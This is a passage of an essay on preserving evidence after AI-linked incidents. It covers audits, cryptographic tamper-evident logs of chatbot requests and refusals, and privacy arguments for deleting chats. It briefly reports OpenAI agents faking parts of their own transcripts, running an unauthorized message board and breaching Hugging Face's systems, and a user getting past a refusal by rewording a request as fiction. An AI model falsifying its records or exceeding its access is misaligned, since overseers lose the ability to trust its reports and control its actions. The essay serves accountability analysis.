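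### Proposals for auditors and resident evaluators

After the break-in, METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. According to The Decoder, independent researchers would ideally run or at least review these investigations. The proposal would give outsiders what METR had in August, possibly with a wider scope, but it would still depend on the developer's consent.

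The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants to make outside audits routine. If auditors adopted the levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing* as a common standard, a developer would find it harder to present a six-day visit as a full investigation. The standard would not give auditors a right of access, so they would still need either the developer's agreement or a law that requires audits.

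Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined such a law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning it would let established companies shape the rules in their favor.

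The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

| Proposal | What gives outsiders access | Would they see raw records after an incident? |
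|---|---|---|
| METR's incident investigations | The developer's consent | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Audits under *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer's consent, or a law requiring audits | Yes in principle; the level of the audit would determine how much |
| Amodei's plan | New legislation | Only if the law extends evaluators' access to incident records |
| SAFE AI Act draft | New legislation | The likeliest of the four, if government evaluators can read whatever employees can |

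An evaluator who is allowed to test a new model doesn't necessarily have the right to read last month's transcripts or question the on-call staff. For resident evaluators to investigate incidents as well, a law would have to give them that right explicitly and let someone other than the developer decide what to redact.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and operators must give them the same immediate access that regular employees have. It moves inspectors to another plant after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An evaluator with similar access at OpenAI could have seen the June 27 alert and asked why the test was still running, two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. But such an evaluator can read only the records the company has kept, and no US law requires AI developers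 to install the equivalent of a flight recorder.

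## The case for tamper-evident logs of outputs and refusals

Airliners carry flight recorders on every flight because nobody knows in advance which flight will crash. Supporters of tamper-evident logs want AI developers to record requests and outcomes just as routinely. They also want developers to give outsiders, at the time of recording, a small piece of data that would later reveal any change to the log. The developer could then keep the log on its own computers, and an investigator who distrusted the company could still check whether anyone had edited it.

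Subpoenas and outside investigations don't provide this assurance, because both start from records that may have been altered before they were handed over. An executive could have altered them, but so could an AI agent, like those at OpenAI that faked parts of their own transcripts, or an employee who misjudged an alert and was tempted to edit a note afterward.

The best argument for these logs is that they fix the record before the developer knows which entries it might want to change. After the courthouse attack, the developer knows which conversation matters and how it could harm the company, but on the night the man typed his two requests, they were among millions. If the developer had committed itself to a record that night, it could not later replace the fictional scene with a refusal without an outsider noticing. To hide such scenes reliably, it would have to falsify entries in bulk,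 before knowing which ones would matter. The logs would also help an honest developer show that it recorded a refusal weeks before it had any motive to invent one.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns any data, from a one-word prompt to a video, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice for these logs, produces 32 bytes. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If the developer had sent a regulator the hash of the man's chat on the night he wrote it, the regulator could check six weeks later whether the chat file had been altered, without having stored the conversation.

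Sending out a hash for every message would be clumsy for a service with millions of users. A hash chain lets one hash cover the whole log, because each new calculation includes the previous hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits entry 500 of 1,000, the 500th hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who holds the original 1,000th hash can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

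Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this method in *Agent Flight Recorder* on a simulated log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent. They tried an edit and a deletion at each of ten positions. The chain exposed all of these changes except the two to the last entry, because no later hash depended on it.

A more serious threat is a dishonest operator who changes an old entry and then recalculates every later hash. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, rebuilding a chain of 10,000 entries would take about half a second. The new chain is internally consistent, so only someone who kept a hash from the original can tell that it is a second version. In their tests, the verifier caught none of the alternative chains until the system also published its hashes on a public blockchain, and then it caught them all.

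### Merkle trees and signed roots

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, the developer has to supply every later entry as well, including other people's conversations. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

Suppose the chatbot's log has eight entries, and entry 6 records the fictional scene. The software hashes each entry, giving h1 to h8. It then joins each pair of neighboring hashes and hashes the result, so h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. Repeating this step reduces the four new hashes to two, h1234 and h5678, and then to a single hash, the root, which changes if any entry changes.

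If a regulator already holds the root, the developer can prove that entry 6 was in the log by supplying the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The regulator does the rest:

| Step | The regulator calculates | From |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h6 | Entry 6 |
| 2 | h56 | h5, which the developer supplied, and h6 |
| 3 | h5678 | h56 and h78, which the developer supplied |
| 4 | The root | h1234, which the developer supplied, and h5678 |

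If the result matches the root the regulator holds, entry 6 was in the log, and the regulator can confirm this without seeing the other seven entries. Cryptographers call the three hashes an inclusion proof.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries needs twenty hashes, so the developer can prove that an entry belongs to it with about 640 bytes of data.

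The operator of the log regularly signs the latest root, together with the time and the number of entries. Creating the signature requires a secret key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The operator cannot plausibly deny signing a root later, unless someone stole the key.

Outsiders also need to know that the operator only ever adds to the log. Suppose an auditor kept Tuesday's signed root, h1234, from when the log had four entries. By Wednesday the log has eight entries, and the operator supplies h5678. The auditor combines it with h1234 and gets Wednesday's root, which shows that the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had replaced entry 3 overnight, it could not have found a value of h5678 that produced Wednesday's root. This is called a consistency proof. For most log sizes it needs a few more hashes, but it stays about as short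 as an inclusion proof.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has relied on such logs for years. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks a certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no way to look up which certificates existed in its name.

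Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, published as a technical specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit each new certificate to public logs built on Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they didn't order. Chrome and Safari now reject public websites' certificates that lack these promises.

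In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. Google found more in the logs within a few minutes. Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for web addresses nobody had registered. This is close to a real test of the argument for tamper-evident logs, because a company gave an incomplete account of its own conduct and outsiders discovered this without asking it for anything.

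But certificates are easier to monitor than chatbot requests. They are public, and a website's owner knows which ones should exist. Browsers also reject unlogged certificates, making them nearly useless, whereas a chatbot's answer works just as well without a log entry, and the person who receives it may be the least likely to complain. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that logs can reveal errors and later changes, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal an AI output the developer never logged.

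### SCITT: receipts for any signed statement

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general version of the same idea in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a system they designed mainly for statements about software, such as component lists or security test results. But recording a statement in the log doesn't require interpreting its contents.

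An organization signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules for accepting statements, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The receipt is an inclusion proof signed by the service. Anyone with the service's public key can check it, even offline and years later.

Because SCITT receipts have a common format, a court's expert could check those of different developers with the same software. A developer can register the hash of a sensitive document instead of the document itself. It can also register the same statement with several services, so that no single operator has to be trustworthy. Each service has to put its own acceptance rules in the log, which makes them hard to change quietly. But the architecture lets a developer run the service itself, so a law or contract would have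 to require an independent operator.

Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves who made it but not that it is true. Organizations can also register some statements and leave out others. Birkholz and colleagues advise rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service. If a court followed this advice, it would give no weight to a claimed refusal without a receipt, so developers would have a strong reason to log refusals but no reason to log harmful outputs.

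### What the refusal-events draft would record

Kamimura's proposal, which followed the wave of abusive Grok images, tries to solve this by counting refusals and outputs together. For each request, the software logs an ATTEMPT when the request arrives, before any safety check begins, and then logs exactly one of three outcomes. Every entry has its own ID, a timestamp and the identity of the AI system.

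| Entry | What it records | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | A request arrived | Hash of the prompt; type of input, such as text or image | Session ID, hashed user identity, model, policy |
| DENY | The system refused | ID of the attempt | Risk category and score, reason, whether a person was involved |
| GENERATE | The system produced content | ID of the attempt | Hash of the output |
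| ERROR | The system failed | ID of the attempt | Error code and message |

The most important part of the design is that the software logs an ATTEMPT before the safety check. This commits the developer to a record of the request before the system has decided what to do. If the software logged requests only after the check, a developer could record the ones its filter caught and omit the ones that got through.

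In the courthouse case, the log would contain an ATTEMPT and a DENY for the question about the guards, and an ATTEMPT and a GENERATE for the novel scene. If police found the scene on the man's laptop, they could hash it and look for the same hash in the log. A match would tie the text to the chatbot and to a particular evening. The comparison works only on an exact copy, because one extra space changes the hash.

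It also works only if the developer chose to log output hashes, which the draft makes optional. A developer that did the minimum would have a log showing that its system produced something that evening, but not what. The session and user fields are optional too. Without them, an investigator could not see that the refused question and the novel scene came from the same man, or that he got around the refusal by rewording his request.

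The categories suit image generators better than chatbots. An image filter either blocks a picture or doesn't, whereas a chatbot may decline and still give partial help, as ChatGPT did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Kamimura doesn't say how to log such a reply, so two developers could both follow the rules and still log it differently.

The log must never contain the prompts themselves, so that it doesn't become a collection of harmful material. Someone else therefore has to keep the originals. If the man and the developer had both deleted the chat, the log would show only that an unknown request arrived at 9:40 p.m. and the system answered it. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full records separately and encrypt each with its own key, so the operator can open three records for an auditor and leave a thousand others closed. They note that anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for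 example through a subpoena, can read everything in it.

The draft defines only the entries. A longer specification, CAP-SRP (Content/Creative AI Profile – Safe Refusal Provenance), sets out how a developer should chain and sign them and how to bundle them with receipts and public keys for a regulator or auditor. VeritasChain's *CAP v1.0*, released in January 2026, has three levels of conformance. Bronze requires a hash chain, basic logging and six months of storage, but not refusal entries, so a company could advertise Bronze conformance without logging any refusals. Silver adds the refusal entries, a daily commitment to an outside party and two years of storage. Gold adds real-time verification, special hardware to protect the signing keys and five years of storage.

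Version 1.1, released in March, adds entries for account bans, referrals to the police and policy changes. After a shooting, these may be more useful than the refusal entries. If OpenAI had logged its referral criteria in this way in June 2025, it could now produce the text and prove that its reviewers had those rules at the time.

### The matching-counts rule

Because every attempt must have exactly one outcome, an auditor can check the log with simple arithmetic:

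attempts = denials + generations + errors

Suppose one hour of the log contains 1,000 attempts, 55 refusals, 940 generations and 3 errors. The outcomes add up to 998, so two attempts have no recorded outcome. Each outcome carries the ID of its attempt, so the auditor can identify those two and ask about them. The explanation may be innocent, such as a request still waiting for human review, but the developer has to give one. The auditor can also catch an attempt with two contradictory outcomes, or a refusal that refers to no attempt, which suggests that someone invented it.

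Now suppose that the two missing outcomes turn up, but that the chatbot also answered five requests through a route that never created log entries. The log would contain 1,000 attempts and 1,000 outcomes, so the counts would match even though the chatbot handled 1,005 requests.

Attempts and outcomes still match if the developer removes an attempt together with its outcome. Once a transparency service has registered the pair, removing it would make the next consistency proof fail. Before that, nobody outside would notice, so the delay before registration matters. Kamimura suggests registering entries daily for voluntary use, within minutes for companies with legal duties to keep records, and within seconds for the highest assurance. Daily registration would give a developer time to remove an exchange that its filters flagged the same day, but an exchange that seemed harmless until an attack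 six weeks later would already be registered.

A false label doesn't change the counts either, because if the developer answers a request and logs a DENY, every attempt still has one outcome. Even a truthful DENY shows only what the system decided. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), another proposed format for AI records, requires separate entries for a decision, the instruction that follows it, the action taken and the observed effect, because a decision to block something doesn't prove that it was blocked. Abak adds that a company with a valid key can sign a false report at any of these stages.

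Supporters have sometimes oversold the rule. *Why We Need Cryptographic Proof of What AI Refused to Generate*, a February 2026 article promoting CAP-SRP, promised a record with "No gaps. No tampering." and compared the rule to double-entry bookkeeping. The comparison also shows the rule's limit, because the books still balance when a shopkeeper pockets cash without ringing up the sale. The books don't show the missing sale, so tax inspectors catch him by counting his stock and deliveries.

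Kamimura's claims have become more careful. In August, Kamimura wrote that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging. The October version claims only that it makes gaps detectable among the attempts a developer has registered. Kamimura leaves requests that bypass the log to outside mechanisms, such as secure hardware, and adds that these alone do not show that a developer logged every request.

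### Collusion, split views and guessed prompts

Kamimura's design also fails if the developer and the transparency service collude. They could leave out an entry before anyone else saw the root, or register a false one and backdate it. Using several services makes this harder, since all of them would have to take part.

A dishonest service could also keep two versions of the log. It might show a regulator a tree of 1,000 entries that includes the courthouse scene, and show a victim's lawyer a tree of 1,000 entries in which a harmless exchange replaces it. Each tree would pass every inclusion and consistency proof. But the service would have signed two different roots for a log of the same size, and anyone who held both could prove the deception. The protection therefore depends on people comparing the roots they receive, or on the service publishing each root where everyone can see it. Browser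 makers, researchers and website owners have reasons to watch Certificate Transparency logs, but nobody yet has the job of watching logs of AI refusals.

Hashing does not fully hide the prompts. A hash cannot be reversed, but someone with a copy of the log can guess a prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. Guessing works best on short, predictable requests, such as a question about a named person. Kamimura recommends restricting access, limiting how quickly people can search the log and deleting old entries, but none of this helps once a copy has leaked. The draft does not call for mixing a secret random value into each prompt before hashing it, which would defeat the guessing if the developer revealed that value only for the prompts under investigation.

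### Who is behind the proposal

The draft has one author, Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, which also publishes CAP-SRP. VeritasChain describes itself as an independent, nonprofit and vendor-neutral standards body, and it sets certification requirements for another of its specifications. In a separate draft on proving the origin of photographs and videos, Kamimura (2026) gave a company, VeritasChain Co., Ltd., as the affiliation. An organization that promotes its own standard has an interest in seeing others adopt it. That is a reason to rely more on the draft's technical details than on the claims in the promotional article, though it doesn't make the design wrong.

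Kamimura's draft is easy to confuse with SCITT itself because it has SCITT in its title. The IETF published SCITT as a proposed standard after public review, but it has not endorsed the draft.

No large AI developer is known to have adopted the scheme. In October Kamimura reported no known implementations outside VeritasChain, and nobody had yet assessed VeritasChain's own demonstration software against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor had accepted a bundle of these records as evidence. The field is also unsettled. *Refusal Transparency* (2026), a separate draft from July, proposes a different record for actions that an AI agent's controlling system has refused to allow.

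### What logging costs

Measurements published in 2026 suggest that the cryptography takes little time and storage, which would address developers' possible objection that logging every request this way would slow their systems or cost too much. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and 512 bytes to store it, compared with 272. Kao (2026) measured 28 microseconds per event in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. Kao's records are all the same size, so their length reveals nothing about their contents.

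For a chatbot with a billion requests a day and two log entries for each, the figures from *Agent Flight Recorder* imply about one terabyte of new log data a day and slightly more than one processor core running continuously. A real service would also need spare capacity and backup copies, but this is tiny compared with the computing power needed to generate a billion replies. Kao reports a higher storage figure of a few gigabytes per million events, compared with half a gigabyte at 512 bytes per event.

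Publishing the roots can cost very little, because one root covers any number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing 1,000 roots would cost $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. At the lower price, a developer could publish a root every minute for about $3.30 a day. The researchers acknowledge that using a transparency log or a timestamping company instead of a blockchain may be cheaper and simpler if both sides have agreed in advance to trust it.

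Making sure that an entry survives a crash is harder. A computer normally holds new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk, and a power failure before then erases it. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how waiting for the disk affects speed on a single desktop-class machine. The software handled 27,193 requests a second when it could leave entries in memory, but only about 242 when it had to write each one to disk before replying. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

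Few chatbot users would notice a 16-millisecond delay, but at that rate the hypothetical service would need roughly 100 such machines, each keeping its own log. Databases often reduce the time per record by writing many records to disk together, but Beshane did not test this. Beshane's system also issues a signed receipt that shows whether the entry had reached the disk, so a developer can't pass off a temporary record as a permanent one.

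Recording everything an AI agent does is more demanding than recording a chat. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that stores an agent's whole run, including tool use, as one sealed package. In a test with 314 machines, the system lost no packages, but it accepted only 61.6 uploads a second however many arrived, and the slowest 1 percent of uploads took about 27 seconds or more. Seyedkazemi Ardebili attributes the limit to software that handled uploads one at a time, which better engineering could probably fix.

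The authors all tested their own prototypes, mostly on artificial data, and none of them measured a commercial chatbot. Some caution is in order. Beshane admits that an earlier paper on the same system reported speeds that the released software did not reproduce. The papers also leave important questions open:

| Source | Main result | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | That every action reached the recorder |
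| Beshane | 27,193 requests a second in memory; about 242 when writing each to disk | Which model ran, and that the operator kept only one version of the log |
| Kao | 28 microseconds per event; a few gigabytes per million events | That nobody misused the signing key |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | 61.6 uploads a second; 65 percent of the expected types of evidence captured | That the holder of the key signed a true record |

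Logs can also miss ways that agents influence each other outside the channel that the system records. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proves several guarantees about assigning blame among agents, but these require the agents' influence on one another to pass through the logged messages. A log of official messages between OpenAI's agents would have missed their unauthorized message board, although a log of every command they ran should have included their posts.

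Those posts would have been useful only if someone had kept the text. Similarly, a chatbot's log can prove that a saved conversation is genuine but cannot recover a deleted one. To get much evidence from hashes and receipts, a developer would also have to store what people wrote for months or years, in case one of them turned out to be dangerous.

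## The case for keeping fewer records

Almost none of the people whose messages a developer would store for investigators will ever hurt anyone. Many have told a chatbot about an affair, a debt or a diagnosis that they have kept from their families. Privacy advocates think it is wrong to expose all of them to leaks and searches to help reconstruct a small number of crimes. They want developers to delete most chats soon after people write them.

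### How stored chats get out

Quartz reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said people, especially the young, use ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach." OpenAI (2025) said in a court brief that people also give it their household budgets, intimate details for their wedding vows and confidential business plans.

A stored chat can reach strangers. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats leaked before any court released them. A divorce lawyer can subpoena a chat, and a government can ask for the names of everyone who discussed a banned medical procedure or a planned protest.

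In 2006 the US Justice Department made a broad demand for search queries from Google to help defend a law meant to keep pornography away from children. The judge refused and, according to OpenAI's brief, rejected the argument that the text of a query could not identify anyone, since a person might search for their own name together with "third trimester abortion." That same year AOL published about 20 million searches with the users' names replaced by numbers, and *New York Times* reporters used the searches to find a 62-year-old widow in Georgia.

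Deletion protects against all of these risks, because nobody can steal or demand a chat that no longer exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, has long advised online services to log as little as possible for this reason. Privacy may also prevent some harm. A man who is afraid he will hurt someone may be more willing to say so, and to listen to a suggestion that he get help, if he doesn't expect a stranger to read the conversation. It is hard to know how often this happens, because when a conversation goes well there is no incident to study.

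### A privilege for AI conversations

In June 2025 Sam Altman called for an "AI privilege" and wrote that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. A privilege is a rule that keeps certain conversations out of court, even when they contain relevant evidence. *The "AI Privilege" Delusion* (White, 2025) quoted Altman's post and attacked the idea. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire said he could imagine a privilege for a chatbot that clearly announces it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. He called that very different from treating every chat like a psychiatric session.

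The comparison with doctors is a better argument for confidentiality than for deletion. Doctors generally have to keep their notes for years, and a patient can waive the privilege and let a court see them. Since a 1976 court ruling, therapists in California have also had to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, and many other states have similar rules. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI denies that it had any legal duty to warn the police. A privilege without a duty to protect others would give AI developers more secrecy than therapists have.

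### What privacy law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to limit the personal data they handle to what they need for a stated purpose, a rule known as data minimization. The law also bars companies from keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

Neither rule limits storage to a set number of days. A developer could keep some chats for the stated purpose of investigating serious misuse, but it would have to show why it needs those chats and why it needs them for that long. The right to have one's data erased also has exceptions, including one for data a company needs for legal claims.

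Canada's federal privacy law sets similar limits. British Columbia's privacy law also sets a minimum retention period. An organization that uses personal information to make a decision directly affecting someone must keep the information for at least a year so that the person can ask to see it. Banning someone's account is arguably such a decision. If so, a developer that deleted the flagged chats a week after a ban would violate that law.

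In May 2026 four Canadian privacy commissioners published the results of a three-year investigation of ChatGPT. According to OIPC of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026), the commissioners found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information to train its early models and had released ChatGPT without rules for deleting data. OpenAI has since adopted retention schedules. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT* advises other companies to adopt them before launching a product.

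One of the four was British Columbia's commissioner, whose office is also trying to make OpenAI hand over information about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's use of ChatGPT. A retention schedule is compatible with such a demand because it makes a company decide in advance what to keep and for how long. An investigator can then tell whether a missing chat was deleted on time or disappeared for some other reason.

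Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. Scassa (2026) noted in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* that OpenAI had disputed the commissioners' jurisdiction, partly because it had no physical presence in Canada at the time, and that reform of Canada's privacy laws has stalled.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A major public dispute over deleting chats arose from a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to erase.

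Three days later, Wang (2025), in *Order*, declined to change her ruling. She was concerned that a user might get around the *Times*'s paywall with ChatGPT, hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they might be infringing copyright.

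The order covered consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most companies that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, wrote that it did not cover large business and university accounts, or customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but the company said it would continue to store some data from April to September of that year, excluding conversations from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's ban in June and her request for a campus attack scenario in August fall in that period, so the stored data may include chats that she deleted.

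OpenAI argued in its brief that no court had ever issued such a sweeping order, and compared it to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email. It also said that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006 percent of the data was relevant. It offered two alternatives, and the publishers rejected both.

Under the first option, OpenAI would preserve a user's chats if the publishers could show that the user had generated relevant outputs. But the publishers could hardly identify those users without seeing the logs.

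The second was a comparison of two random samples, one of chats that OpenAI normally keeps and one that mixed those with chats it would normally delete. Mixing them would make a difference harder to find. Suppose deleted chats make up a tenth of the total and are twice as likely to copy an article. The rate in the mixed sample would then be only 10 percent higher. If 0.001 percent of the chats OpenAI keeps are relevant, the low end of a range the publishers gave later, two samples of 20 million would contain about 200 and 220 relevant chats, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. A sample of 20 million deleted chats would contain about 400, a difference that would be hard to miss. A regulator who wants to know whether dangerous users delete more of their chats should therefore ask for a separate sample of deleted ones.

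### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI still had. They asked for 120 million and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI proposed. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample, not just the chats involving the publishers' works, because the other chats could help show whether ChatGPT competes with news sites.

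OpenAI's best argument was that removing names does not make a chat anonymous. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) said its process would not remove medical details, financial information or confidential source code. It pointed out that the *Times* had cited the same kinds of information when it resisted handing over 82,150 of its own ChatGPT logs.

The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2025), replied that the privacy concern was a "pretext." They noted that a protective order would let only a small group of people see the chats. A *Times* spokesperson said that no user's privacy was at risk, according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. This claim was too strong, as the newspaper's own reporting on AOL had shown.

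Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order were enough to protect those interests. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because users had "voluntarily submitted" them to OpenAI. Privacy advocates have reason to worry about that distinction because it applies to every chat a user types.

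Redactions meant to protect users almost ruined the evidence. According to the publishers' later motion for sanctions, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the data "unusable" (News Plaintiffs (2026)). The publishers also complained that OpenAI had redacted their own websites' addresses, MediaPost reported. In January, OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions.

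OpenAI now says its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the sample, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 833,000 chats. The publishers say the sample is skewed. In their motion, they allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected chats because it had kept deleting chats while the preservation order was in force. They also allege that OpenAI told the court that preparing even 20 million chats would be a heavy burden, when it already had a searchable set of 78 million with identifying details removed.

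An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*), and the company told the court in August that it had not violated the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The sanctions motion still appears to be pending. In early November, the publishers were also waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide much of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

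If the allegation about the 78 million chats is true, it weakens OpenAI's standing as a defender of privacy more than it weakens the case for privacy. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, similarly said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data.

The dispute is good evidence of the drawbacks of preserving chats in bulk, but an investigation after an attack is usually much narrower. The publishers were searching 20 million chats for perhaps a few hundred relevant ones by unknown people. Police investigating a shooting generally have a suspect's name and don't need to read anyone else's chats.

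### Services that keep nothing, or cannot read what they keep

No preservation order can save chats covered by a zero-retention contract, because the developer never stores them. OpenAI's brief says that the *Times* itself became a customer in June 2023 under a contract that barred OpenAI from keeping certain chats. A newspaper has sources to protect, and hospitals and law firms have similar reasons to want such terms.

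Other services aim to keep chats secret even from the company that runs them. Ordinary encryption is not enough, because the model has to read a message to answer it. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which handles some requests from its devices. The device encrypts each request so that only approved servers can open it. Those servers erase the request after answering it and give Apple's staff no way to look inside them. Outside researchers can inspect the software the servers run. Proton's Lumo chatbot encrypts saved chats with keys that only the user controls, although Proton's servers still have to process each message in readable form.

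Suppose the courthouse attacker had used a service like Apple's and then wiped his phone. Nobody could establish what he asked, whether the model refused or what was in the fictional scene. Unless the service kept a record of its alerts, nobody could tell whether a filter had flagged anything either. The developer would not know whether its system had refused him, so it could not honestly claim a refusal. Investigators might still get his account and payment details, and tests of the same model would show how it tends to answer.

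Defenders of chatbot services that keep no records reply that police solved crimes long before chat logs existed, and that nobody expects a record of every conversation between friends. But police could question a friend who had helped plan an attack, whereas if a chatbot keeps no record, they can't find out about the conversation from either the model or the company.

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* announced plans for encryption that would make chats inaccessible "to anyone else, even OpenAI." It also said that automated systems would look for safety problems and might pass threats to someone's life to a small team of reviewers. Chats on such a service would therefore stay private unless the software flagged them. If it flagged the attacker's refused question but not the novel scene, reviewers would receive the same misleading half of the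 record that a dishonest developer might release.

### Four compromises

The developer could delete each chat and keep only its hash. This would protect users from almost any leak, although someone could still guess short prompts. Investigators could confirm that a saved copy was genuine, but they would learn almost nothing about a chat that nobody had saved.

Disclosing one user's records is close to OpenAI's first offer to the publishers, and it suits a shooting much better than a copyright case. It gives investigators the full text and protects the privacy of everyone except the user and the people mentioned in the chats. Investigators could still miss a second account held by the same user, and one person's chats would not show how well the safeguards work in general.

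The developer could keep every chat for a short, fixed period, even if the user deletes it, and then erase it unless an incident triggers a freeze. ChatGPT already keeps most deleted chats for up to 30 days. Because freezing a chat is less intrusive than reading it, the law could let police or a victim's lawyer demand a freeze with weaker evidence than a warrant requires.

The difficulty is deciding how long to keep records. The next table shows which exchanges would have survived if the developer had frozen the account on the day of the attack and no earlier flag had extended storage.

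| Exchange | Time before the attack | 30-day limit | 90-day limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge: questions about past school shootings | Same day | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Courthouse (hypothetical): refused question and novel scene | 6 weeks | Erased | Kept | Kept |
| Tumbler Ridge: advice on a gun part | 6 to 10 weeks | Erased | Kept | Kept |
| Tumbler Ridge: campus attack scenario | 5 to 6 months | Erased | Erased | Kept |
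| Tumbler Ridge: chats that led to the ban | About 8 months | Erased | Erased | Kept |

A 30-day limit would have lost most of the important evidence. Keeping flagged chats for longer would have saved those that led to the ban, but it would not save chats that the filters missed. A one-year limit would have saved everything in the table, but it would have required storing a year of conversations from more than a billion people, including conversations they had tried to delete.

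Storing chats for longer would be less dangerous if no single organization could read them. The developer could encrypt each conversation and divide the key among itself, a court and a privacy commissioner, so that any two of the three would have to act together to open it.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives three holders the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), then erases the key. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the vertical axis, at 7. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that prevents a single point from revealing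 even partial information about the key.

Splitting the decryption key among three holders, any two of whom can decrypt the chat, protects users if a hacker or a dishonest employee gets into one organization. Investigators can still get the full text when two holders agree. But the developer's system handles the chat in readable form before encrypting it, so a dishonest developer could keep a secret copy or encrypt an altered one. It could also delete the encrypted file, leaving the other two holders with nothing to decrypt.

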